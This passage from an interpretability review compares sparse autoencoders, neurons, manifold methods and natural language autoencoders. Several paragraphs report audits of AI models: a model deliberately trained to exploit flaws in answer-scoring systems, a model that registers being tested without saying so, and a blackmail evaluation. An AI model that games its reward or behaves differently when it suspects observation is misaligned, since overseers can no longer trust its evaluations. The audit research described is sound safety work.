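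Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, tried to fix the descriptions. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens that activated the latent predicted the tag. They discarded latents that seemed unlikely to affect the output, as well as rare tags, and kept the 50 best pairs. On several forums, steering Gemma 2 9B with these latents scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench. Latents with randomly chosen automated descriptions did about as badly as before.

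This is good evidence that poor descriptions were much of the problem, but prompting still did better overall. The concepts and layers also differed from those in AxBench, and prompting scored higher with the new concepts, which suggests that they were easier. Most importantly, Jørgensen and Hansen selected the concepts that their SAEs represented best, which isn't an option for someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept.

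### Steering between languages

In *CLaS-Bench*, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering could make Llama 3.1 8B answer in a chosen language. They used 70 questions in 32 languages, or 2,240 questions for each target language. The score, out of 100, is the harmonic mean of how often the answer is in the right language and how relevant it is.

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Difference in means, residual stream | 84.5 |
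| Language-specific neurons | 80.1 |
| Prompting, with the instruction in English | 67.7 |
| Linear probe | 48.6 |
| Difference in means, SAE latents | 42.3 |
| PCA | 15.1 |

The SAE version subtracts average codes instead of average activations and then decodes the difference, so the steering direction lacks anything about a language that the SAE fails to encode. It put only 29.5% of answers in the right language, compared with 83.5% for the residual-stream version. Its results varied a lot by language, with scores of 85.4 for Chinese but 10.0 for Japanese, where the residual-stream version scored 84.6. Gurgurov and colleagues suggest that the SAE's training data may have covered some languages poorly.

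The gap of 42.2 points doesn't isolate the effect of the SAE, because the residual-stream version steered at layer 20 and the SAE version at layer 25. Gurgurov and colleagues chose settings separately for each method, and SAEs were available for only five layers. Their tuning results favour a strength of 15 for the SAE version, but their list of final settings gives 5, so the SAE version may not have run at its best. Lamsiyah and colleagues conclude that the result shows an advantage for one complete procedure over another. A fairer test would compare both versions at every layer that has an SAE, with the strength tuned separately at each.

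The ranking of the simpler methods also changes with the model. Prompting did badly here partly because Llama tended to answer in the language of the question even when asked for English. On a second model, Aya Expanse 8B, prompting scored 90.2 and the difference in means 83.1. Aya had no public SAEs, so the SAE results come from Llama alone.

### SAEs for unknown concepts

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs' failures come from detection and steering, where the researcher supplies the concept, and their successes from discovery, where the researcher supplies a question and looks for a concept that answers it. That concept can be a familiar one. For example, an editor who knows what surprise is may not know that surprising headlines get more clicks.

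With the simpler methods, the researcher has to know what to look for, because a prompt has to name the concept and a probe needs labelled examples of it. Subtracting the average activation for unpopular headlines from the average for popular ones would give a single direction that mixes everything that distinguishes the two groups. An SAE produces a long list of separate candidate features, and the researcher can pick out those that predict popularity.

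A latent can also be useful for discovery even if it is too unreliable for detection. If a latent for surprise responds to only 60% of surprising headlines, a detector based on it would miss the other 40%. But a researcher can use the latent only to form the hypothesis that surprising headlines get more clicks, then test it without the latent. To do this, the researcher can ask a language model to mark every headline that expresses surprise and compare their clicks with those of the other headlines.

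HypotheSAEs, a method that Movva and colleagues published in 2025, turns this into a procedure:

1. Convert each text into an embedding, train an SAE on the embeddings and compute each text's code.
2. Select the few latents that best predict the outcome, for example with LASSO, a linear regression whose L1 penalty sets most weights to zero.
3. Have a language model describe each selected latent. The description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that express surprise get more clicks".

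Movva and colleagues compared HypotheSAEs with asking a language model for hypotheses directly, with topic models and with counts of short phrases. They also ran the same procedure without the SAE, selecting coordinates of the embeddings instead. According to Peng and colleagues, HypotheSAEs produced more statistically significant hypotheses than any of these, and raters found its hypotheses more helpful. The comparison with the version without the SAE is the most informative because it isolates what the SAE contributes.

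Researchers have since extended the method. A latent may predict clicks only because it responds to political headlines, which are already known to be popular. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) therefore accounts for such known factors in step 2. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) combines the search for hypotheses with formal statistical tests of many concepts at once, which help to rule out latents that predict the outcome only by chance.

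The same approach can show how language models differ, without anyone having to specify the differences in advance. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Smith and Nanda co-authored, presents a toolkit that generated the hypotheses that Grok-4 asks users for more context than GPT-5 does (a measured difference of 45.6 points) and that GPT-OSS-120B presents information in tables more often than a Qwen3 model (38.1 points).

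These successes don't show that SAEs recover the features a network uses. HypotheSAEs is used to look for patterns in texts and in how people respond to them, and the embeddings are only a convenient way to represent the texts. Peng and colleagues also cite an example from inside a language model. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Using an SAE-like method, they found that a latent for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the line, before the model wrote a second line ending in that word. This suggested that the model had planned its rhyme, and separate intervention experiments supported that idea.

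### Which comparisons were fair

The probing tests were fair for someone who has labelled examples and needs a classifier, and they show that a linear probe is the better choice. They are weaker as a test of whether SAEs find a model's true concepts. In the thesis *Towards More Interpretable AI With Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels (2025) takes the results as a sign that SAEs may not capture those concepts. Marks disagrees, arguing that even a perfect SAE might not produce better probes. With enough clean examples, a linear probe can learn exactly the distinction that the labels make, so there may be little left to improve. Nanda replied that he would have accepted a slightly lower score, but that a clear gap suggests the SAE missed the concept or the model has no single concept of harmful intent.

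Marks sees more promise in a third kind of task, where researchers know the concept but can't get data that isolate it. His example is the classifier that confused profession with gender, from which he and his colleagues removed the gender cue without any balanced examples. This is a fairer test of what SAEs add, since an ordinary probe would have no suitable data to learn from. But simple baselines have weakened this case too, since deleting gendered words from the texts also worked well. Similarly, in Anthropic's audit of a model with a hidden objective, searching the training data by meaning was a good alternative to SAEs.

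SAEs have their clearest advantage in discovery, especially when there are many texts, a measured outcome and an easy way to check each hypothesis. There is less evidence for this than there is against SAEs on known concepts. The developers of HypotheSAEs ran the main comparison with baselines, and several of them also wrote the position paper. Another participant in the exchange with Marks pointed out that it's still unclear whether SAEs suggest better hypotheses about a model's behaviour than methods that need no access to its activations and no compute-intensive training beforehand.

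## Evidence for other units: curved structures, neurons and text

All these comparisons test single latents or small sets of them. If a network doesn't represent its concepts as single directions, an SAE could do poorly on these tests no matter how well researchers train it. Work published in 2026 makes a case for three other units: curved structures that span several directions, the network's own neurons, and passages of ordinary text.

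### Days of the week in a circle

A single direction suits a concept that varies only in how strongly it is present, but not the days of the week, which form a cycle. In 2024, Engels and colleagues found that language models arrange the days in a circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, which came mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes the same circle in Llama 3.1 8B, along with a curved surface for colours and curves for temperatures and years. Researchers call such shapes manifolds. When the Goodfire team moved an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday, the model's predictions also changed smoothly, so the curve isn't just an artefact of plotting.

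Suppose the days of the week lie on a circle of radius one, with Monday at (1, 0), Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78) and Wednesday at (−0.22, 0.97). Two directions along the axes can describe every day, but only if coefficients can be negative. Most SAEs don't allow negative coefficients, so they need at least three directions to cover the circle, with up to two active at once. Seven latents, one pointing at each day, also reconstruct every day perfectly, but with only one active at a time, so sparsity favours the seven. Someone who reads the descriptions of these latents one at a time will see the names of the days but not that the days form a circle.

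### Capture, tiling and dilution

The Goodfire team generalises the linear representation hypothesis by treating an activation as a sum of a few points, each on its own manifold. The original hypothesis is the special case in which every manifold is a straight ray. An SAE captures a manifold if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct all of it. Alternatively, latents can tile the manifold, with each covering a region. If different regions use almost entirely different latents, as with the seven days, the manifold is shattered. In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap a lot, but no small group can reconstruct the whole manifold.

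*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* proves that an SAE can capture a manifold under three conditions. A group of directions in the dictionary must exactly span the flat space that contains the manifold, the SAE's error on the manifold must be small, and the dictionary's directions must not be too similar. For a manifold that needs $k$ dimensions, the cosine similarity between directions must stay below $1/(2k-1)$. For a circle this limit is 1/3, so the directions must be more than about 70 degrees apart. When all three conditions hold, an ideal sparse decoder will reconstruct the manifold accurately from that one group. The theorem assumes that training has already found the right directions, and it doesn't establish whether a trained encoder will choose them. Real dictionaries also break the similarity condition, since Zhang and Wang found many pairs of latents with a cosine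 similarity of 0.7 or more.

To see what training does in practice, the team built 48 known shapes, including circles, spheres, doughnuts, spirals and Möbius strips. They placed the shapes in a 128-dimensional space, generated activations by adding up points from a few of them, and trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents. They measured how well they could reconstruct each shape when the number of latents used was limited to the number of dimensions the shape needed. Reconstruction was best with about four active latents. With fewer, the SAE shattered the shapes, and with more it diluted them. Recovering shapes, like recovering simple features, therefore depends heavily on the number of active latents, which nobody knows how to choose for a real model.

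In Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, all the SAEs trained on Llama diluted the manifolds. The team trained five designs, from L1 to Matryoshka, with 64 to 256 active latents, and kept only SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. Reconstructions of a manifold kept improving long after the number of latents exceeded its number of dimensions. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that were active for years ending in a particular digit and others that indicated the decade. For temperature, the paper shows one latent for cold weather and another for extreme heat, which are accurate descriptions but don't show that the two belong to one scale.

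### Putting the pieces back together

The Goodfire team tried to recover such scales by grouping latents according to when they are active. They borrowed the Ising model from physics, which assigns a probability to every pattern of active and inactive latents:

$$\ln p(s) = \text{constant} + \sum_i a_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\, s_i s_j .$$

Here $p(s)$ is the probability of the pattern $s$, $s_i$ is 1 if latent $i$ is active and −1 if it isn't, and $a_i$ accounts for how often it is active overall. The coupling $c_{ij}$ is positive if two latents tend to be active together and negative if one tends to be inactive when the other is active, after allowing for all the other latents. Seven latents that each stood for one day of the week would have strong negative couplings, while a small group that captured the whole circle would have mostly positive ones. Strong couplings of either sign indicate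 that the latents belong together.

These couplings clearly separated latents for colours, days and temperature, and so did a simpler measure, the probability that one latent is active given that another is. Cosine similarity between decoder directions, which earlier work had used, failed to separate them. The test was small, with only three latents for each concept. Applied to a whole SAE, the method found groups for temperature, colour and political bias and, unexpectedly, for degrees of uncertainty and measurement error in scientific writing. But latents that respond to several things blur the groups, and the team calls the method a workaround.

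Manifolds might explain some earlier failures of SAEs. A circle can be divided in many equally good ways, so two training runs may divide it differently. Steering with one latent could push an activation off the curve, to a point that no text would produce. Both explanations are plausible, but the latents that persisted in Peng and colleagues' SAEs tended to be the common ones, which suggests another cause of instability. An accurate reconstruction must still preserve the geometry somewhere in the code, which counts in favour of SAEs, but the code doesn't arrange that geometry usefully.

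Goodfire says it is developing architectures that look for manifolds directly. One way to do this is with a block-sparse dictionary, which groups directions into small blocks and limits the number of active blocks instead of active latents. Within an active block, the coefficients can take any values, including negative ones. A block of two directions could then represent all seven days and would count as one active unit on each, which removes the incentive to learn seven latents. Researchers still have to choose the block size, and the block describes a whole plane instead of just the circle, so it can also represent points that correspond to no day, such as the circle's centre.

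### The case for neurons

Researchers turned to SAEs because neurons seemed too polysemantic to interpret. Several studies in 2026 conclude that researchers gave up on neurons too early. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE latents, and used them to trace circuits. Marks and colleagues' 2024 work on feature circuits had suggested that neurons were less sparse than SAE latents.

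*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Cammarata, makes the boldest version of the argument. It revisits InceptionV1, the vision model with the neuron for cat faces and car fronts. In 2019, Cammarata and a colleague found the circuit that first illustrated superposition, in which a car feature seemed to spread across unrelated dog neurons. He now thinks they misread it, because no later neuron recombines the car feature. When he first studied InceptionV1, almost none of its last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. After he retrained it with modern architectural improvements and the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of them were.

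For the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. A pole is either the positive or the negative side of a neuron's activation, since neurons in current models can take both signs. The estimates come from preliminary audits, and he says they depend on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as "one thing". He thinks much of the remaining polysemanticity comes from neurons that begin responding to related things during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

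A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gives firmer measurements for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had a single role, or one role that mattered far more than the rest. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron's behaviour, and another model used it to distinguish, with 95% accuracy, passages where the neuron fired from random text. This test is easy because an imprecise description can pass it, just as "stop" can pass as a description of a latent for "don't stop". In two harder tests, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron, and the agents could write texts that activated neurons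 more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

These sparsity figures come from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9% rise in loss. In larger models the share was smaller, but the number was larger:

| Family | Sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
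| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The largest Gemma 3 model has 62 layers, so it needs about 4,600 neurons per layer. For one site in the same model, Google DeepMind recommends SAEs with 30 to 60 active latents, although the SAEs' reconstructions would raise the loss by a different amount. inneratom-ai also found that Tigges and colleagues had left out an expert that every token passes through. When that expert is included, their rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%. A full account of one token could therefore be very long, even if every neuron in it were easy to describe. These findings don't contradict the claim that each neuron has one main job, which inneratom-ai plans to test separately.

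### What a neuron adds to the output

Much of the evidence for polysemantic neurons concerns the inputs that activate them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at neurons' outputs instead. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector, scaled by its activation, to the residual stream. To interpret these vectors, they used the J-lens, which *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) describes as a way to find the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The J-lens is a linear map computed by averaging gradients over many positions in many texts.

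For example, one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B contributes "John" both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's inputs mix computer security with the Bible, but its output has a single meaning, which the automated description of its inputs doesn't mention. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most of those layers. Facts were usually spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The 1% figure relies on the J-lens, so it could be too low if the lens fails to show a second concept.

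Neurons also did fairly well on practical tasks. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods. They usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword search. So neurons share the SAE's weakness in detection, but they don't require training a dictionary.

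### Superposition without polysemantic neurons

The usual argument for SAEs starts from polysemantic neurons, so it is much weaker for MLP neurons if most of them have one main role. Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the model. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that something like it occurs in the residual stream, where compression is much more necessary, but that having it everywhere would cause too much interference.

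The 12 MLPs in GPT-2 Small have 36,864 neurons in total, all of which write to a residual stream of 768 dimensions. Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, their output vectors could not all be orthogonal, so an SAE trained on the residual stream would still have overlapping features to separate. But the output vectors already provide a long list of candidate directions, so researchers may not need to learn another, although this list omits whatever the attention layers write.

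Other researchers still regard neurons as the wrong unit. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) describe neurons as polysemantic and dictionary learning as one remedy. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that principal components explained the vision model AlexNet more completely than neurons did, and were easier to understand. AlexNet dates from 2012, so this result is compatible with Cammarata's view that later architectures made neurons cleaner. It suggests that only some ways of building a network produce clean neurons.

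### Explanations as the code

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) does without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, kept the autoencoder's goal of reconstructing an activation, but replaced the sparse code with a written explanation. Each training step works as follows:

1. The verbalizer, a copy of the model under study, receives an activation in place of one token's usual vector and writes several explanations of it, each under 500 tokens.
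2. The reconstructor, a copy of the model's earlier layers, reads each explanation and predicts the activation.
3. Gradient descent trains the reconstructor to reduce its squared error.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the verbalizer, with a higher reward for explanations that led to a smaller error. Ordinary gradients can't pass through the choice of words.

This reward doesn't require the explanations to make sense, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both parts on summaries, written by Claude, of the text leading up to each token. After this step, the reconstruction explains 30% to 40% of the variance, and reinforcement learning raises this to between 60% and 80%. The explanations could still contain a private code, so they also paraphrased them, shuffled their bullet points and translated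 them into French. These changes made the reconstruction only slightly worse, which suggests that most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

The explanations often include false details. One explanation of a passage about Korean historical records included the name of a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more often correct than claims about specifics, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. These checks cover only claims about the text, as there is usually nothing to compare with claims about what the model is doing internally.

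Researchers can still test such statements by editing them. In one experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to give an odd number, but its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, reconstructed an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's own activation. This produced odd answers more often than adding a random vector did. The edit changed only how the explanation described the reward, so it probably didn't simply push the model towards particular numbers. An attempt to change a planned rhyme from "rabbit" to "mouse" worked only about half the time.

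### Natural language autoencoders in audits

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the explanations described the user as a native Russian speaker before the prompt mentioned vodka and well before the model wrote any Russian. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they later found prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language. An SAE might have shown an active latent for Russian, but the explanations also linked the language to an assumption about the user.

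The team also looked for signs that Opus 4.6 represented a situation as a test without saying so. They sampled 50 tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the NLA's explanations referred to an evaluation. The share of responses counted exceeded 5% in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those the model's written output never mentioned a test. Among 50 transcripts from ordinary coding work, the method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. The rate fell or stayed the same when the researchers made test prompts more realistic. But the measure is rough. On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the NLA detected less awareness of being tested than the model expressed in words.

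The most direct comparison with SAEs used the model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in the systems that score answers. Its training data included documents about an invented academic paper that listed these flaws. An AI agent investigated the model with different sets of tools, and succeeded if it found that the model knew it was exploiting documented flaws. With an NLA, the agent could succeed without the training data. SAEs didn't reliably help in any configuration. They revealed latents for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not for the idea that connected them. When the agent could search only the pretraining documents, simple search worked well and the NLA added nothing.

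Neither the NLA nor the SAE had the invented paper in its own training data, but the NLA still had an advantage because its verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, which had already learned about the paper. The SAE is trained from scratch. An explanation that names the paper may therefore come partly from what the verbalizer had already learned, not only from the activation. An auditor can still use it as a clue, but it is weaker evidence of what the activation contains. The result also depended on the layer. Explanations from an NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned the exploited scoring systems, while those from one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned only individual habits.

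## Symmetry found in networks that were not built for it

In image networks, the choice between neurons, latents and curved structures is more complicated because the same shape can appear at any angle. Most of these networks have no built-in rule for rotation, but many learn families of features that are rotated or mirrored copies of one another. Researchers had found such families among single neurons before they applied SAEs to images.

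### Undoing a rotation inside the network

Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, looked for a simple rule connecting the activation for an image $x$ with the activation for a transformed copy $gx$. For each transformation, they fitted one matrix and one offset to be used for every image:

$$\phi(gx) \approx A_g\,\phi(x) + b_g .$$

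If an activation contains enough information to reconstruct the image, some rule must map it to the activation for the rotated image, because one could reconstruct the image, rotate it and run the network again. That rule could be very complicated, so finding a linear rule is a much stronger result than showing that some rule exists.

They tested this on AlexNet. Their map moves each part of the activation to its new position in the image and then mixes the channels, which are the outputs of the layer's filters. They gave AlexNet transformed photographs, used the map to undo the transformation at one layer, and classified the result with the remaining layers. AlexNet's error on unaltered photographs was 43%.

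| Where they applied the map | Error, flipped top to bottom | Error, rotated 90 degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 75% | 75% |
| First convolutional layer | 43% | 44% |
| Third | 46% | 47% |
| Fifth | 51% | 53% |

A linear map repaired nearly all the damage in the first layer and most of it in the fifth. Left-right mirroring needed no map, since the error was only 44% without one. In the fifth layer, 255 of the 256 channels were approximately invariant to mirroring, but only 56 were to a quarter turn. This makes sense for a network trained on photographs, which usually still look natural when mirrored but not when turned on their side.

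For the deeper layers, maps trained for classification classified best. Maps trained to reproduce the activation reproduced it more accurately but classified less well. The low error rates therefore show that a linear map can recover the information needed to classify the object, which may be only part of the activation.

### Ten curve detectors

In *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) examined neurons in InceptionV1 and found some of the features that rotate, which a matrix for a whole layer doesn't identify. In a layer called mixed3b, ten neurons respond to curves, each at a different angle. When the image rotates, one neuron becomes less active and another becomes more active. If the ten angles were evenly spaced, rotating the image by 36 degrees would move each neuron's value to the next neuron, which is a form of equivariance.

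Families of line detectors cover only 180 degrees of rotation, because a line looks the same after half a turn, and families of hatched-texture detectors cover only 90. In the middle layers, mirrored pairs are more common than rotated copies. For example, detectors for dog heads facing left and right feed into a later neuron that responds to both. The weights are symmetric too. A curve neuron receives positive input from earlier neurons for curves at the same angle and negative input from those for curves at the opposite angle.

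Olah and colleagues also trained a network in which they forced half of the neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant. It classified images very badly, partly because they hadn't tuned it, but it learned detectors for curves, object boundaries and parted fur. They had predicted that features similar to the original neurons would appear, so this result supports their reading of those neurons.

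The symmetry is only approximate. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) measured how the ten neurons responded to artificial curves with different angles and radii. The best curves raised a neuron's activity up to 24 standard deviations above its average. But no neuron responded strongly to curves in two fairly wide ranges of angles, and barely visible changes to a curve could shift the response by several standard deviations. "Double curve" neurons, which respond to curves at two very different angles, partly filled the gaps.

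### Measuring whole layers

Finding families by eye is slow and favours features that people recognise. Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert automated the search in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?* (2023). They ran a network on an image and a rotated copy, rotated the original's outputs to line up with the copy's, and compared each channel's output for the copy with every channel's output for the original. A channel that matches itself is invariant, and a match with another channel suggests a family like the curve detectors.

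In a small convolutional network trained on handwritten digits, the early and middle layers had much more equivariance than invariance to rotation, so the network had mostly learned rotated copies of features in separate channels. Training on rotated digits made little difference to these layers. Convolutional networks also had more rotation equivariance in their intermediate layers than vision transformers did. But across six large networks, the amount of rotation equivariance in those layers barely correlated with accuracy on ordinary photographs. Rotated copies may therefore be common without helping classification much, though six networks are too few to be sure. The measure also takes the best match among all channels, so a layer with more channels is more likely to have a good match by chance.

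These methods make an assumption about how a layer's features transform, and a wrong assumption can badly distort the results. *Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) tested one existing measure on four networks that process sets of points. The measure ranked a network with guaranteed rotation equivariance as the least equivariant and an untrained network as the most.

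Their own measure uses dot products between the activations for different inputs. These dot products don't change if rotating the inputs applies the same rotation or reflection to all the activations. A similarity score called centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the dot products before and after the inputs are rotated, and equals 1 if they are the same apart from an overall scale. On the same four networks, the score was 1 for the network guaranteed to be equivariant, 0.991 for one trained on rotated data, 0.958 for one trained without rotated data and 0.54 for the untrained one. A score below 1 rules out exact equivariance of this kind, but a score of 1 doesn't prove it. Each layer gets only a single score, so the measure can't identify which features form a family.

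### More curve detectors

Researchers can use SAEs to look for family members that aren't visible as single neurons. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on the network's first five well-studied layers, using 5 billion activations for each. In mixed3b, the dictionary had eight times as many latents as neurons and covered the branch where the curve detectors are concentrated. Tests with artificial curves revealed latents that closely matched the known neurons and new ones that filled several of the gaps.

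One double curve neuron contributed mainly to three latents: one for each of its two angles, and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third latent was a flaw in the SAE. In SAEs with a stronger L1 penalty, the third latent's maximum activity fell while that of the two single-curve latents rose. This fits the idea that the neuron holds parts of two features in superposition. But Gorton calls the paper "a very early report" and gives examples instead of a systematic count.

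The additional curve latents may also be tiling one continuous structure, as with the days of the week, so their number doesn't show how many separate curve features InceptionV1 has. *Structuring Sparsity* (Fel, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) used block-sparse dictionaries to study InceptionV1 and found a single continuous manifold of curves that all the known curve neurons read from. A block's strength indicates whether a curve is present, and the position within the block indicates which curve.

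If they are right, the gaps are angles that the neurons happen to cover poorly, and there is no correct number of curve detectors to find. Fel and colleagues also tested their blocks on artificial sums of known shapes, which fit the assumptions behind block sparsity exactly. The blocks recovered 93% to 97% of the variance in each shape's contribution, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE.

### Group crosscoders

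Someone still has to recognise which latents belong together. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) tried to automate this by including the transformations in training. A group crosscoder is a crosscoder trained on activations from rotated and mirrored copies of the same image, instead of activations from several layers or models.

The group has 32 members: 16 rotations in steps of 22.5 degrees, each with and without a mirror flip. A training example works as follows:

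1. Run an image $I$ through InceptionV1 and record the activation $x_0$ at one position in mixed3b. Positions with large activations are more likely to be chosen.
2. Transform the image in all 32 ways and run each copy through the network.
3. For each copy, record the activation at the place where the original position ended up. Stack the 32 activations into one long vector $x$. One of them is $x_0$, since doing nothing is a member of the group.
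4. Encode $x_0$ alone, and use the code to predict the whole of $x$.

The encoder and decoder are

$$f(x_0) = \text{ReLU}(W_e x_0 + b_e), \qquad \hat x = W_d\, f(x_0) + b_d ,$$

and the loss, averaged over the training examples, is

$$\mathcal L = \lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x_0)\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert_2 .$$

Here $W_{d,i}$ is the dictionary vector of latent $i$. As in SAEs without normalised directions, the penalty includes its norm. Each dictionary vector has 32 blocks, one for each transformation. For a layer with 480 channels, an ordinary SAE direction contains 480 numbers, while a group crosscoder's dictionary vector contains 32 × 480 = 15,360. The first block is what the latent adds to the original image's activation, and the others are what it adds when the image is rotated or mirrored.

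An example with a smaller group shows how these blocks reveal a family. Suppose the group has only four clockwise quarter turns, and the network has one neuron each for curves that open up, right, down and left. The latent for a curve opening up has the blocks (up, right, down, left), because those neurons become active in turn as the image rotates. The latent for a curve opening right has the blocks (right, down, left, up). The blocks in each position correspond to different neurons, so the two vectors have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0. Moving the second vector's last block to the front makes the vectors identical, with a similarity of 1.

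Gorton therefore measures the similarity of two latents as the highest value over all such rearrangements:

$$S_{ij} = \max_{g\in G}\ \cos\big(W_{d,i},\; g\,W_{d,j}\big).$$

The transformation $g$ changes the order of the blocks but not the numbers inside them. A rotation shifts the blocks in a circle, while a reflection swaps the mirrored blocks with the unmirrored ones and reverses part of the order.

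Comparing the blocks *within* one vector shows the symmetry of the feature itself. In the small example, a latent for a horizontal line would have the blocks (horizontal, vertical, horizontal, vertical), which repeat after half a turn. In the trained crosscoder, the blocks of a line latent also matched again after 180 degrees, while those of curve latents matched only after 360. This agrees with what Olah and colleagues had found by hand, and the comparison did not require labeling the latents as lines or curves first.

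Gorton plotted the latents in two dimensions, with similar ones close together, and they formed clusters that largely matched the families researchers had already proposed. One cluster ranged from angular corners to more rounded shapes. The latents of an ordinary SAE formed less distinct clusters, but that plot used plain cosine similarity, which can make rotated copies look unrelated. Some or all of the improvement could therefore come from the new similarity measure instead of the crosscoder. A fairer comparison would record how active each ordinary latent is on all 32 copies of many images, then look for the best rearrangement in the same way. The paper describes this as an earlier approach but gives no results for it.

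All the results come from one layer of one network. The clusters were judged by eye, and the paper shows the block comparisons for only three latents. The decoder also grows with the size of the group, because it needs a block for every transformation. Rotations in steps of one degree, with reflections, would need 720 blocks. A family of curves still takes up several latents, each of which stores its own version of what happens under every rotation.

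### Orientation in vision transformers

Vision transformers divide an image into patches and can combine information from distant patches in the first layer, so it's less obvious that they would learn local features such as curves. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) found latents in the second layer of one vision transformer that each respond to curves at a particular angle and together cover all angles. The paper calls this "a form of rotational equivariance". A complete family of such latents must cover all angles, but this coverage doesn't establish that rotating an image changes their activity by a fixed rule.

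Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (August 2026), in *IRIS*, compared orientation selectivity across several families of vision transformers. They showed each model 720 images of gratings, which are patterns of parallel stripes, covering every combination of 36 orientations, five stripe widths and four stripe positions. They recorded activations at nine depths in each network.

To obtain units they could count, they trained a separate ReLU SAE with 2,048 latents for each model and layer. They used activations from 256 photographs, rotated at random because ordinary photographs contain more horizontal and vertical edges than slanted ones. They then averaged each latent's activity over the patches of a grating and tested whether it preferred some orientations more strongly than it would if the orientation labels were shuffled. The orientation recruitment score is the share of latents that passed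 this test.

The share was highest in the earlier layers. It fell earliest in AIMv2, a model trained to predict images piece by piece, while MAE, which learns to fill in hidden patches, kept the most selective latents in its deeper layers. The selective latents were typically about as sharply tuned as cells in the primary visual cortex, with their response falling to half its peak when the grating turned 15 to 40 degrees from the preferred orientation.

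These latents are weaker evidence of symmetry than the curve families. The test scores each latent separately and doesn't check whether latents are rotated copies of one another. It can also count a latent with only a slight preference if its activity changes smoothly with orientation. Mohan and colleagues used the same SAE settings everywhere to compare the scores directly, but the same L1 penalty has less effect on larger activations. Unless the activations have similar scales, some of the difference between models could come from how sparse their SAEs are.

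A second measure avoids this problem by using the original activations to test whether gratings with similar orientations have similar activations. In most models, this relationship strengthened and then weakened with depth. It lasted until about 60% of the way through the DINOv2 and DINOv3 models, but collapsed about 10% of the way through AIMv2 and was still strengthening in the last layer of MAE. The type of training seemed to matter more than the model's size.

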